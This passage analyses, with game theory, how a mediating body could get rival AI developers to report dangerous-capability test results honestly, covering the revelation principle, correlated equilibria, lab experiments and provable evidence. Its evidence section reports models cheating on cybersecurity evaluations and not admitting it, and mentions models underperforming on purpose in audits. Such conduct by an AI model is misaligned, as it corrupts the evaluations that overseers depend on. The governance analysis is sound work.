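| π(*a<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>j</sub>* \| …) | The mediator's rule: the probability of recommending this pair of actions after these reports | 1 for "both wait" |
| δ | A plan for disobeying, which turns each recommendation into the action actually taken | Turns "wait" into "ship" |
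| u<sub>i</sub> | The developer's payoff | 4 or −2 |

A false report changes only what goes into the rule. The developer's true type stays the same, and so do its payoffs and its beliefs about its rival. The inequality tests only obedience when *t<sub>i</sub>′* is the true type, and only honesty when δ leaves every recommendation unchanged. It must hold for every developer, true type, possible report and δ. A tie satisfies it, which matters for developers with alarms.

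If nobody has private information, there is nothing to report, so only obedience to the mediator needs testing. Myerson points out in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* that the condition then reduces to Robert Aumann's 1974 correlated equilibrium, an older concept for mediators that only give advice.

The unknowns in designing a rule are the probabilities π. The inequality only multiplies them by fixed numbers and adds the results, so the constraints are linear. If the mediator's aim is also linear, such as the highest total expected payoff, the best rule is the solution to a linear program, which computers solve routinely. Gan, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Coordination in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems*, trace this observation to Myerson's 1982 paper and note that it requires finite numbers of types and actions. The running example has 16 unknowns, one for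 each combination of two reports and two actions. Each developer has two true types, two possible reports and four ways to respond to the advice, so there are 32 inequalities, four of which compare honest obedience with itself. Five developers would still give only 1,024 unknowns, so computing the rule is easy compared with finding out what *m* is.

The best rule may have to sacrifice some beneficial outcomes to keep people honest. In an example from Myerson's lecture, an object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $20 or $100 to a buyer, with equal chances. If a mediator recommended a sale whenever the buyer reported a higher value than the seller, at a price halfway between the two reports, a seller with a value of $0 would expect a profit of $30 from reporting honestly and $45 from claiming $80. Among plans that treat both sides alike and keep everyone honest, the one with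 the most trade has the mediator call off one in six sales when the seller's and buyer's values are $0 and $20, or $80 and $100. As a result, one in nine mutually beneficial sales doesn't take place. The running example needs no such sacrifice as long as *m* is at most 1.5.

### Why it is enough to study one kind of mediator

Developers could communicate in many ways, such as holding several rounds of calls, going through lawyers, or having a committee publish averages. The revelation principle, which several economists discovered independently in the 1970s, makes it unnecessary to analyze each arrangement separately. Any outcome that rational players can reach in equilibrium through any system of communication can also be reached in equilibrium with a mediator to whom everyone reports honestly and whose advice everyone follows.

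The proof starts with any arrangement and any equilibrium of it, however much lying that equilibrium involves. A mediator receives a description of each developer's strategy, and the developers tell it their true results. It works out what each developer would have said in the original arrangement, lies included, what messages each would have received, and what each would then have done. It recommends that final action to each developer. If A could gain by lying to this mediator or disobeying it, then A could also have gained in the original arrangement, either by acting as though its result were different, which Myerson calls "lying to himself", or by choosing a different action at the end. But the original strategies were an equilibrium, so no such gain was available.

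In one version of the open exchange, both developers ignore each other's announcements and ship only if their own result is clear. The equivalent mediator advises each developer to ship if it reports clear and to wait if it reports an alarm, regardless of the other's report. Under this rule, each developer does best by reporting honestly and following the advice, but the rule accomplishes nothing.

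The principle is most useful for ruling out arrangements. If no rule satisfies the inequality and improves on silence, then no hotline, committee or series of meetings can improve on silence either, as long as the developers exchange only unverified claims. The principle does not imply that a real body should be a single mediator who collects raw results, because the original arrangement may be easier to run or to trust.

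### When reports recur

The principle becomes more complicated when developers report repeatedly, as they would when testing one model after another. It still holds for Nash equilibrium, the concept used so far, but Nash equilibrium allows threats that nobody would carry out. Economists therefore often prefer sequential equilibrium, which also requires sensible behaviour and beliefs after events that should not occur in equilibrium.

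Gerardi and Myerson explain that this makes no difference in a single round as long as every combination of types is possible. An honest player then never receives advice it couldn't have expected, so obeying is always sensible. The running example meets this condition because each of the four pairs of results has a probability of 1/4. If some combinations are impossible, a communication equilibrium can rely on a player obeying absurd advice that it would receive only if somebody had lied. Gerardi and Myerson construct a two-player game in which the apparent benefit of communication depends on such advice and disappears once players are required to behave sensibly throughout.

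*The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that the principle does not hold in general for sequential equilibrium when there are several rounds. In their example, Player 1 chooses A, B or C, and later receives a private signal. C is bad for her whatever happens. The mediator also chooses A or B, and Player 1 wants the two choices to differ. Player 2 sees whether they differ and decides whether to punish her. The mediator can deter her from trying to make them differ only with a threat of punishment. But Player 2 is willing to punish only if he believes that she chose C by mistake and then received one particular signal. If she had made that mistake, she would report whatever made punishment least likely, so a mediator that relies on her reports can't give him good reason to believe that this happened.

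The solution is an extra message, a "free pass", which the mediator sends with a vanishingly small probability. Somewhat like an amnesty, it promises Player 1 that the mediator will almost certainly ignore what she reports later. With nothing to fear, she reports honestly, even if she has made a mistake. If the mediator tells Player 2 to punish her, Player 2 can then suppose that she had a free pass and confessed, which makes the threat of punishment credible. The standard mediator cannot send a free pass, because such a message is neither a report of private information nor a recommended action.

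Sugaya and Wolitzky also identify cases in which the principle holds. These include games with a single player and games in which the players have either private information or hidden actions but not both. Developers that report to a pooling body fall outside these cases because they have private results and also choose for themselves what to ship or use in-house. The principle's failure affects the messages the mediator needs, but not the outcomes it can achieve. Every outcome possible in sequential equilibrium can still be found by studying honest reports and obeyed advice under Nash equilibrium, then excluding "codominated" actions. No belief could justify such an action, given what the player knows and the presumption that the others will avoid codominated actions too.

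Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2019 draft of the same paper lists other settings in which similar principles fail, including those with hard evidence (reports that come with some proof) and those in which the mediator cannot fully commit to its rule. A pooling body under pressure from a government or a large member might well belong in the second category, since it could be tempted to change its advice after seeing an alarming report.

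### When information works as a reward

The two-developer example assumes conditions that favour the mediator. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, Dai and Merotto (2026) study when a mediator can change the outcome at all in a broad class of games. In these games, each player wants to do more when the others do more, such as firms that raise their prices when competitors do. As in the running example, the mediator can reward a report with information. But a truthful player gives up the chance to push its rivals towards the behaviour it would like, and the information has to make up for that loss.

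If firms compete on price and know only their own costs, a mediator cannot make honest reporting profitable, whatever the distribution of costs. A firm with high costs wants to charge a high price, but it benefits less than other firms when its rivals charge more, because it earns less on each sale. If firms instead know only the demand for their own product, a mediator can help, as long as the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. A firm that reports low demand accepts lower prices from its rivals on average. In return, it sometimes learns from the mediator that all the firms reported low demand. A firm that reports high demand faces higher prices from its rivals and gets no extra information. This resembles the rule for A and B, in which a sender that reports an alarm keeps its rival out of the market but gets no information.

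Dai and Merotto find that an open exchange can fail where a mediator succeeds because, as in the running example, a player's public message changes what its rivals do but not what the player hears from them. They note a parallel in Goltsman and Pavlov's model of firms with private costs, where announcements convey nothing but a mediator with a simple threshold rule can convey information under some conditions.

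In Dai and Merotto's model, though, information has the same value to every type of player. In the running example, it is valuable only to a developer with a clear result, because a developer with an alarm waits regardless of what it hears. The mediator can therefore offer information that attracts exactly the developers who would otherwise send false alarms. This is probably part of why the two developers can reach the ceiling of 0.75 each, while honest reporting in Dai and Merotto's model always falls short of the best possible outcome whenever sharing has any benefit. A developer whose alarm came from a borderline test might also want to know its rival's result before deciding, and would then be more like the firms in their model.

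Dai and Merotto also find that informative communication becomes harder to sustain as fewer players have access to the mediator. If their finding carries over, a pooling body that two of five leading developers refused to join would lose those two developers' reports and find it harder to get informative reports from the other three.

### The developer with an alarm

As in the open exchange, a developer with an alarm is indifferent between reporting it and keeping quiet, since it can wait and get 0 either way. All its other options are worse. With *m* = 1, concealing the alarm and following the advice yields −1.5, and reporting honestly but shipping anyway yields −4.5.

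The rule is still a communication equilibrium because the definition allows ties. But the mediator's contribution depends entirely on these reports, and the developer is no better off for making them. The information that rewards honest reports of clear results is of no use to a developer that has already decided to wait.

Suppose that reporting an alarm has a small legal or commercial cost, *c*. Any positive cost is enough to stop developers from reporting, so two developers could each lose a gain of 0.5 from the arrangement because of a cost of 0.01.

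However, a developer might also be harmed by its rival's mistake. A disaster involving one company's model could bring restrictions on the whole industry or put customers off AI products in general. Let *h* be the loss to each developer when the other ships despite an alarm. If A has an alarm and reports it, both wait and A gets −*c*. If A conceals it, there is an even chance that B's result is clear. The mediator then tells both to ship, B does so, and A loses *h*. Otherwise B has reported an alarm and both wait. Concealing the alarm therefore gets A −*h*/2 on average, so A does at least as well by reporting only if *c* is at most *h*/2.

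Similarity between the models also makes this condition harder to meet, because a developer that gets an alarm has some reason to think its rival has probably found the same thing and will stop without being warned. If results agree 80% of the time, the developer sees only a 20% chance that its rival is about to ship on a clear result, so reporting is in its interest only if *c* is at most *h*/5.

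The cost of reporting can also encourage honesty, because it may fall on false alarms too. A developer that raises a false alarm and then ships would get *m* − *c* instead of *m*, so the rule can tolerate a market advantage of up to 1.5 + *c*. With *m* = 2 and *h* = 2, both types of developer would be honest if *c* were anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Ziv's wasteful announcements work the same way, with burned money instead of lawyers' fees. But this works only if a false alarm costs as much as a real one, and it may cost less, because a developer that knows its model is fine may worry less about what a court or a regulator would eventually find.

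Developers would also be more willing to agree to report before a test than to report an alarm after one. Before testing, with *m* = 1, each expects 0.75 − *c*/2 if both always report alarms, and 0.25 − *h*/4 if they don't communicate. Each therefore prefers that both report as long as *c* is below 1 + *h*/2. After the test, a developer that finds an alarm will report it only if *c* is at most *h*/2. If *c* is between these two limits, both developers would agree to report every alarm, but each would break the agreement once it found one. Similarly, in Dai and Merotto's model, players who decide before learning their types whether to give the mediator access to their information can achieve outcomes that later, voluntary reports cannot. A mediator would get reports more easily if it recruited developers before their tests and could audit them afterwards than if it waited for them to come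 forward.

### Other ways the same game can go

Even a well-chosen rule does not guarantee honest reporting. Suppose that B always reports clear, whatever its result, and ignores the mediator's advice. A's report then can't influence B, and the advice A receives gives it no information about B's result, so A may as well do the same. Each developer ships if its own result is clear, just as it would without a mediator, and neither can gain by changing its behaviour on its own. Every such game has an uninformative equilibrium like this, whatever rule the mediator uses.

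Each developer either prefers the honest equilibrium or is indifferent. A developer with a clear result gets 1.5 instead of 0.5, and without the added costs, one with an alarm gets 0 in either case. That might encourage them to coordinate on honesty, but the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium they will play. History and habit could easily decide it, and companies whose lawyers have spent years telling them to share nothing are already in the habit of withholding results.

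How bad the wrong equilibrium can be depends on the game. *The power of mediators* (Fujii, 2025) bounds the loss for games in which players choose among shared resources and each additional user adds less value, as with commuters choosing routes. If the players' types are independent, even the worst communication equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible total, though in one example the best such equilibrium achieves only four fifths. If the types are correlated, the guaranteed share can shrink towards zero as the number of players grows. The two developers' game is outside this class because shipping can have negative payoffs, and its uninformative equilibrium achieves only a third of the best possible total.

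*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) reports an experiment with a mediator of this kind. Pairs of participants divided a resource that would shrink if they fought over it, and each participant privately knew whether they were strong or weak. Some pairs sent messages directly to each other, while others sent them to a computer that ran the best possible mediation rule, which all participants knew. In theory, the computer should have led to less fighting. Participants were more honest with it, and especially more willing to admit weakness, but they fought about as often as those who talked directly.

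Casella and colleagues attribute this partly to the game having many equilibria and partly to the best one being fragile. The computer's rule sometimes left players uncertain about their opponent's strength. If players departed even slightly from full honesty, rejecting some of the computer's recommendations became the better choice, and conflict rose sharply. Participants didn't behave randomly. Their departures from the ideal strategy reduced their individual payoffs only slightly, so they had little reason to avoid them, but together those departures produced a lot of conflict.

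The rule for A and B is more robust. Suppose that developers with alarms conceal a fraction *k* of them and then wait, which doesn't lower their payoff in the basic example. With *m* = 1, a developer with a clear result that reports honestly and follows the advice sometimes ships when its rival has a hidden alarm, so its expected payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.5 − *k*. Sending a false alarm and then shipping still yields 1. The rule can therefore still work when developers conceal up to half of all alarms. Beyond that, advice to ship is so unreliable that developers with clear results do better by sending false alarms.

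## What random and private recommendations add

The rule for developers A and B involves no randomness. A mediator can also choose recommendations at random and tell each developer only its own, which can help even developers that have nothing to report.

### A draw without private results

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses a game called chicken, whose payoffs could also describe two developers deciding whether to release a model. Neither has a private test result, and both know all the payoffs. If both wait, each gets 6. If only one releases, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both release, each gets 0, perhaps because two rushed launches cause an accident.

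Each developer would like to do the opposite of its rival. The game has two equilibria in which one ships and the other waits, but nothing determines which one ships and gets the 7. In a third equilibrium, each randomises independently. If B waits with probability *w*, A expects 6*w* + 2(1 − *w*) from waiting and 7*w* from shipping. These are equal when *w* is 2/3, and A then expects 14/3, or about 4.67, whichever it does. The same goes for B, so both ship one time in nine.

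Now suppose a mediator chooses with equal probability among "both wait", "only A ships" and "only B ships", and privately tells each developer its own part. If both obey, each expects a payoff of (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5. A developer that hears "ship" knows that its rival heard "wait", so shipping yields 7 and waiting yields 6. A developer that hears "wait" knows that its rival is equally likely to have heard "wait" or "ship", so waiting yields an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and shipping yields (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both developers therefore do best by obeying, which makes the draw a correlated equilibrium.

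The mediator has to keep the draw private. If it announced all of it, both developers would know when the result was "both wait", and each would want to ship for 7 instead of 6. After a public draw, developers will follow only advice that is already an equilibrium of the game, so the mediator can only choose among the three equilibria above. The highest equal payoff it can give them is 14/3 each.

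A private draw can raise each developer's expected payoff above 5 if it favours "both wait". With a probability of 1/2 for that outcome and 1/4 for each of the others, the expected payoff is 5.25.

| Arrangement | Both wait | One ships | Both ship | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public coin toss for who ships | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Independent randomising | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4.67 |
| Private draw, equal odds | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 5 |
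| Private draw favouring "both wait" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5.25 |

The last arrangement has no margin for error, because a developer that hears "wait" expects 14/3 from either waiting or shipping. If it suspects that developers sometimes wait after hearing "ship", it does better by shipping. Equal odds lower each developer's expected payoff by 0.25 but make the arrangement much more robust, because obeying "wait" remains the better choice until developers that hear "ship" wait a third of the time.

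A random draw cannot help if each developer does better by shipping whatever its rival does. Aumann shows this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players could each average 3 by tossing a coin to decide who gives way, but the player who lost the toss would refuse. The two developers would be in the same position if each got more than 2 when both shipped, since 2 is what a developer gets from waiting while its rival ships. A developer that fears being left behind more than it fears a double launch would ignore any advice to wait.

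Randomness doesn't help in the running example either, where a developer with a clear result does better by reporting a false alarm and then shipping once the market advantage *m* exceeds 1.5. The mediator could try to deter this by sometimes letting a developer that reports clear ship even though its rival reported an alarm. If it does so with probability *q*, a developer with a clear result expects (3 − (3 − *m*)*q*)/2 from honesty and *m*(2 − *q*)/2 from lying and shipping. Honesty is at least as good only if 3(1 − *q*) ≥ 2*m*(1 − *q*), so *m* still can't exceed 1.5 unless *q* is 1. When *q* is 1, the developers do what they would have done without a mediator. For *m* between 1.5 and 3, randomising after two clear reports doesn't help, because it lowers an honest developer's payoff without lowering a liar's.

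### Vague advice between possible combatants

Random advice is more useful when it can hide information that one player would exploit. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani developed the model of conflict behind Casella and colleagues' experiment in *Mediation and Peace* (2015). War destroys part of the disputed resource, but a strong player still gets more by fighting a weak one than by accepting an equal split. A mediator hears a private report from each player and either proposes a split or withdraws. War follows if the mediator withdraws or either player rejects the proposal.

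In Casella and colleagues' example, the resource is worth 100, and war reduces it to 70. A strong player takes all 70 from a weak one, and equally matched players get 35 each. If half of all players are strong, the most peaceful rule is as follows.

| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 in the strong player's favour with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 |
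| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise walks away |

A strong player that knew its opponent was weak would reject a 50–50 split, because war would bring it 70. But under this rule, a 50–50 proposal leaves it unsure whether its opponent is strong or weak. The chance that its opponent is also strong is 4/7, so it expects 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50 from fighting. The proposal gives it the same amount, so it has no reason to refuse.

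This vagueness lets the mediator give strong players less than 70 on average when they face weak ones. This matters because a large reward for strength tempts weak players to claim to be strong. The mediator deters them by sometimes quitting when both players claim to be strong, since a weak player gets nothing in a war with a strong one. Under the rule above, a weak player expects 43.75 whether it tells the truth or claims to be strong.

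Without vagueness, the mediator would have to propose 70–30 to every unequal pair. To keep weak players honest, it would then have to walk away from four out of five strong pairs instead of half, which would lower the chance of peace from 87.5% to 80%. By Hörner and colleagues' formulas, 80% is also the best that honest players could achieve by announcing their strength to each other.

Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator does better than direct talk when war is very costly, or when strong players are neither rare nor common. With the numbers above, that means between 40% and 57% of players. If more were strong, everyone would accept an equal split without any communication, and if fewer were, an open exchange could do as well as the mediator. (The comparison covers only brief exchanges of messages, and longer conversations might do better.)

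When war is very costly, the mediator must also guard against a double deviation, in which a strong player claims to be weak and then attacks if the proposal reveals that its opponent is weak. The mediator therefore sometimes proposes an unequal split to two weak players, so that a player who claims to be weak cannot be sure whether its opponent is weak or strong.

More surprisingly, a mediator with no enforcement power prevents as many wars in the model as an arbitrator whose decisions are binding. In the example, an arbitrator would impose a split of 62.5–37.5 on an unequal pair, which a strong player would reject if it could. The mediator's proposals of 70 and 50 also average 62.5, but the strong player accepts both. An advisory body would therefore lose nothing by lacking legal authority, at least in this model.

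The mediator would, however, need to be able to walk away without proposing a split. Two strong players would accept 50–50, so a mediator that wants peace is tempted to propose it every time, and weak players would then risk less by pretending to be strong. Hörner and colleagues argue that a mediator that can't commit to walking away is no more effective than direct talks between the players.

The result also depends on what kind of private information the players have. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for a mediator when each side's secret was its own cost of fighting. What a player can expect from war depends on its opponent's strength but not on its opponent's costs. Evaluation results are more like strength, because one developer's alarming result is evidence about its rival's model. A developer's cash reserves or its investors' patience would be more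 like costs, and a mediator might be much less successful at getting developers to reveal them.

### The theory in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested this rule on 144 participants, mostly undergraduates, in 12 sessions of 12 people. Each player had a one-in-two chance of being strong in half the sessions and a one-in-three chance in the other half. Every participant played 20 rounds with direct messages and 20 with a computer mediator, with new partners and new types each round. The computer's rule stayed on a screen at the front of the room. With one-in-three odds, the best rule involves no vagueness, so comparing the two versions helps show how much vagueness contributes to any problems.

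| | Half strong | One third strong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak players reporting truthfully, direct messages | 31% | 30% |
| Weak players reporting truthfully, computer mediator | 57% | 64% |
| Peace, direct messages | 57% | 49% |
| Peace, computer mediator | 55% | 46% |
| Peace predicted with the mediator | 87.5% | 77.8% |

Strong players mostly told the truth with or without the mediator. But in the sessions with vague proposals, strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of 50–50 proposals. Weak players' lies gave them a reason to reject, because the lies made it more likely that the opponent in a 50–50 proposal was weak. If 57% of weak players were honest and everyone otherwise followed the rule, a strong player could expect about 51 from fighting instead of 50.

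In these sessions, 93% of participants lost less than 5% of their best possible payoff through their choices as strong players, and 64% did so as weak players. Only 5 of the 72 participants always behaved as the most peaceful equilibrium requires.

Peace fell about 30 percentage points short in the other sessions too, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation. In those sessions, weak players falsely claimed to be strong, which made the computer walk away more often than it would have if everyone had been honest. Some strong players also claimed to be weak and then rejected what the computer proposed. They lost nothing by doing this, because a strong player facing a weak one gets 70 from either a settlement or a war. A developer with an alarm is similarly indifferent in the running example, and the experiment suggests that people often won't resolve such ties the way a mediator needs.

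Participants also took turns as mediators, without an announced rule, and did worse than the computer. Under them, 50% of rounds ended in peace when half the players were strong, and 40% when a third were. In the sessions where half were strong, these mediators withdrew only 36% of the time when both players claimed to be strong, compared with 50% under the computer's rule. They were untrained and had no reputation to protect, so a professional body might be more willing to withdraw.

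Other experiments are more encouraging. *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019) found that mediation made participants more likely to reveal what they knew and moderately raised payoffs. Only one side in the game had private information, and, as Casella and colleagues point out, the mediator used a deliberately suboptimal rule.

Experiments with the game of chicken have tested whether players obey private recommendations. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) announced the odds of the possible recommendations, then gave participants their recommendations privately. Participants typically followed the advice only if it came from a correlated equilibrium that paid better than the available Nash equilibria. In Cason and Sharma's *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, participants were reluctant to follow some recommendations when they played against other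 people, but followed them when they played against robots that always obeyed. They still did so when another person received the robot's earnings, so their reluctance came from doubt about what others would do rather than from a dislike of unequal outcomes.

### Deciding who may release first

A pooling body could use a private draw to decide which of several developers releases first, but the experiments suggest it should avoid the draw with the highest theoretical payoff. Casella and colleagues propose changing their rule so that obeying is strictly better than disobeying, and the draw with equal odds does this for the two developers. The body would also have to convince each developer that the others would obey, which may be easier among a few companies that deal with each other for years than among students in a 90-minute session.

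The one-shot game ignores what developers learn over time. Launches are public, so a developer that is told to wait and then sees no launch from its rival will gradually conclude that the rival was told to wait too. Shipping is then worth 7 to the developer, and waiting only 6. Developers would keep following the advice only if they had to commit to their plans for a fixed period, so that by the time they noticed a rival hadn't launched, it was too late to change those plans.

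The body would also have to defend its draws. A developer that lost months of sales would ask why its rival had been allowed to go first, and the truthful answer would be that the choice was random. The body could publish the odds in advance, as the experimenters did, because only the individual draw has to be private. It could also publish each draw once the period was over, so that outsiders could check its record. But when it told a developer to wait, it couldn't explain why without revealing what it had told the rival. Public institutions often have to be more open than this. Hörner and colleagues note that the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure requires full transparency of communications among the parties.

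Vagueness about dangerous capabilities would be harder to justify than a lottery between two models that had both tested clear. In the war example, the mediator has to keep a strong player from learning that its opponent is weak, and sometimes has to let two players fight who would have accepted a settlement. A pooling body that did the same might receive an alarm from one developer and conceal it in its recommendation to another. If the second developer's model then caused harm, few people would excuse the body for staying silent to encourage honest reports in future. The deterministic rule for A and B avoids this problem because every alarm stops both developers, but it works only when the market advantage is modest.

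When all the models have tested clear, the obvious alternative to a private draw is a published rota, with developers taking turns to release first. Nobody would have to keep a secret or trust a random number. In Aumann's game, taking turns yields an average of 4.5 each, only half a point less than the private draw with equal odds. But under a rota one developer releases its model every time, whereas under the private draw both hold back in a third of cases.

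## Evidence behind a report and the choice not to test

Under the rules described so far, developers send the mediator claims without evidence. A real developer also has logs, scores and staff who ran the tests, and it could use these to show that its report is true, not just that it sent the report. Evidence makes some lies impossible and others risky, so it can help a mediator that can otherwise reward honesty only with information. But some results are much easier to prove than others, and a developer that never runs a test has no result to prove or hide.

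### What a developer can prove

A developer can back up an alarm by showing the model doing something dangerous. If a model has broken into a hardened test system, the developer can hand over the log, and an evaluator with access can rerun the test. A developer can't demonstrate a clear result in the same way. More testing makes a clear result more credible but never proves it, because the testers may have failed to bring out a dangerous capability, or the model may have done badly on purpose. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists deliberate underperformance among the things that can spoil an audit.

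Outside evaluators usually find it even harder to support a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026), they often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. Failing to find a dangerous capability under these limits is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks it, while finding one is strong evidence that the model has it.

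Alarms can also be wrong, because models sometimes cheat on tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cybersecurity tests in which a model must follow set rules while hacking a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. In July 2026, AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had checked sometimes tried to break those rules, for instance by searching the internet for the solution. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates for five models over 475 runs each, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

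Successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so it casts doubt on alarms but not on all-clear results. AISI reads transcripts by hand to keep cheating out of its published scores, but notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking the models cannot replace reading the transcripts, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. A pooling body that wanted proof of an alarm would therefore need the full log as well as the score.

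A bigger difficulty is that some real alarms, such as OpenAI's about Astra, are based on a danger that the developer couldn't rule out, not one it demonstrated. The less a developer tests, the more easily it can honestly say that it can't rule something out, so a developer that wanted to send a false alarm would probably choose this kind. If the pooling body accepts only demonstrated dangers, it will exclude these false alarms along with some of the real ones.

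### When silence gives the result away

A well-known theory predicts that people who can prove what they know will end up revealing all of it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces this result, called full unravelling, to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. Suppose a model's danger is low, medium or high, and each developer can prove its own model's level and wants customers to think the model is safe. Developers with low-danger models will prove it. Customers then infer that a silent developer's model has medium or high danger, so developers with medium-danger models will want to prove their level too. Only developers with high-danger models still have reason to stay silent, so customers can infer from a developer's silence that its model is highly dangerous.

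Unravelling works only if people want others to know what they can prove. In the running example, a developer with a clear result would rather pass for one with an alarm, and a developer with an alarm would rather pass for one with a clear result if reporting the alarm puts it at any disadvantage. Neither has a reason to volunteer its evidence. Customers and regulators might change this, since developers want to look safe to them, but those audiences want proof of a clear result, which developers can't provide.

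Unravelling also stops if a silent developer might have no result at all, because developers with alarms can then hide among those that have not tested. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offered two theories of why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without affecting its earnings. In the better-known one, investors are unsure whether the manager has any information. Suppose that half of all models, tested or not, would raise an alarm, and that every developer whose tests raise no alarm can prove it and does so. If every developer has tested, any silent developer must have had an alarm. If a fifth have not tested, the probability that a silent developer's model is dangerous falls to 5/6. If half have not tested, it falls to 2/3.

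Even without such doubts, people disclose less than the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, one participant could choose whether to disclose information to another. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* reports that participants disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. The receivers were evidently not suspicious enough of silence for withholding to backfire.

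### How proof changes the mediator's problem

A mediator can still use evidence that developers would not volunteer. *Communication Equilibria with Partially Verifiable Types* (Forges and Koessler, 2003) extends communication equilibrium to games in which the reports available to a player depend on what is true. Ordinary communication equilibrium is the special case in which nobody can prove anything. When some reports need proof, the mediator's rule has to deter only the false reports that a developer is able to make.

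If the pooling body accepts an alarm only with proof, a developer with a clear result can't report one, which removes eight of the running example's 32 inequalities. These include the inequalities for lying and then shipping against the advice, the double deviation that made the rule fail at a market advantage, *m*, of 2. The developer's best remaining deviation is to report its clear result and then ship regardless of the mediator's advice. That yields *m*/2, compared with 1.5 for following the advice, so the rule now works for any *m* up to 3 instead of 1.5.

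The new limit also stays at 3 when the two results are correlated. Let *r* again be the probability that B's result is clear when A's is. Following the advice yields 3*r*, and always shipping yields 3*r* + (1 − *r*)(*m* − 3), which is no better if *m* is at most 3. Without proof, the limit fell to 3(1 − *r*) for similar models, or 0.6 when *r* was 0.8. Requiring proof therefore removes one of the main obstacles to pooling results about similar models.

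But false alarms disappear only because the body rejects every alarm without proof, and some of those will be real. Suppose that *m* is 2 and half of all real alarms can't be proved. The body counts developers with unprovable alarms as clear, so their rivals sometimes ship when they shouldn't. A developer with a clear result then expects 1.25 instead of 1.5. That is still better than the 1 it would get without pooling, but the body has missed half the dangers. Requiring proof also doesn't stop developers that could prove an alarm from reporting a clear result.

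The revelation principle normally lets a designer consider only rules that make honesty worthwhile, but it can fail when claims are only partly provable. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, worked out when the principle holds. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, goes through their example of a case where it fails. In an evaluation version of that example, developers have clear, borderline or alarming results, and each can exaggerate by one step. All of them want the pooling body to hold back their rivals, but the body wants to do so only if a result is borderline or worse.

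If the body holds back a rival after every report of borderline or worse, developers with clear results will report borderline ones. If it does so only after an alarm, developers with clear results can't exaggerate enough to trigger a pause, but those with borderline results can, and they get the pause the body wanted them to have. The body gets the outcome it wants only because some developers lie. If everyone reported honestly, it would have to hold back rivals after borderline reports, which would again tempt developers with clear results to exaggerate.

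The trouble arises because developers can pass off a clear result as borderline and a borderline one as an alarm, but can't pass off a clear one as an alarm. Green and Laffont's condition for the principle rules out this pattern, which doesn't occur in the running example. Strausz also shows that the body can restore honest reporting by separating the claim from the evidence. The developer says which result it has, and the rule specifies what evidence it must then present. A developer with a borderline result can report it honestly and still present the evidence for an alarm, which a developer with a clear result can't produce.

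### Showing a result only to those who show theirs

Sharing evidence can also reveal too much. In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, two countries are close to war, and one could prevent it by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong. The inspectors would also discover the army's weak point, so the country refuses and the war goes ahead. Similarly, a developer that hands over the log of a dangerous run may reveal how it trained the model or got it to perform at its best.

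DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each player commits in advance to a device, such as a computer program, that discloses the player's information and plays the player's part in an agreed plan only if the other player's device would do the same. Otherwise, it discloses nothing and punishes the other player. With these devices, the players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each player, whatever it knows, at least as much as it could get while being punished. The devices act only on proven information, so no separate condition is needed to prevent lying.

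In the running example, A and B could agree that both ship if both results are clear and that both wait otherwise. If B's device responded to any deviation by shipping regardless of B's own result, A could get no more than 0 by deviating after a clear result, compared with 1.5 for taking part. The size of the market advantage would no longer matter, because A would never have the market to itself. The drawback of this threat is that B would commit itself to releasing a possibly dangerous model.

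Two programs that each wait for the other to disclose could keep checking each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program disclose unconditionally with a small probability, ε, which leaves it slightly open to exploitation. At ε = 1%, a player could gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game by deviating. Each side must also be able to verify the other's commitments. This is harder, and DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems are currently transparent enough for it. A third party that holds both developers' evidence and releases nothing until it has both would be a simpler approximation, if the developers trust it.

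### Audits and penalties

The pooling body could audit some reports afterwards instead of demanding proof with every alarm. When *m* is 2, a developer with a clear result gets 1.5 if it is honest and 2 if it sends a false alarm and ships. Suppose an audit catches the false alarm with probability *p* and the penalty is *F*. Lying then yields 2 − *pF*, which is no more than honesty yields if *pF* is at least 0.5. An audit that catches half of all false alarms needs a penalty of only 1. One that catches a tenth needs a penalty of 5, which equals the most a developer can earn at this market advantage, by having the market to itself after two clear results.

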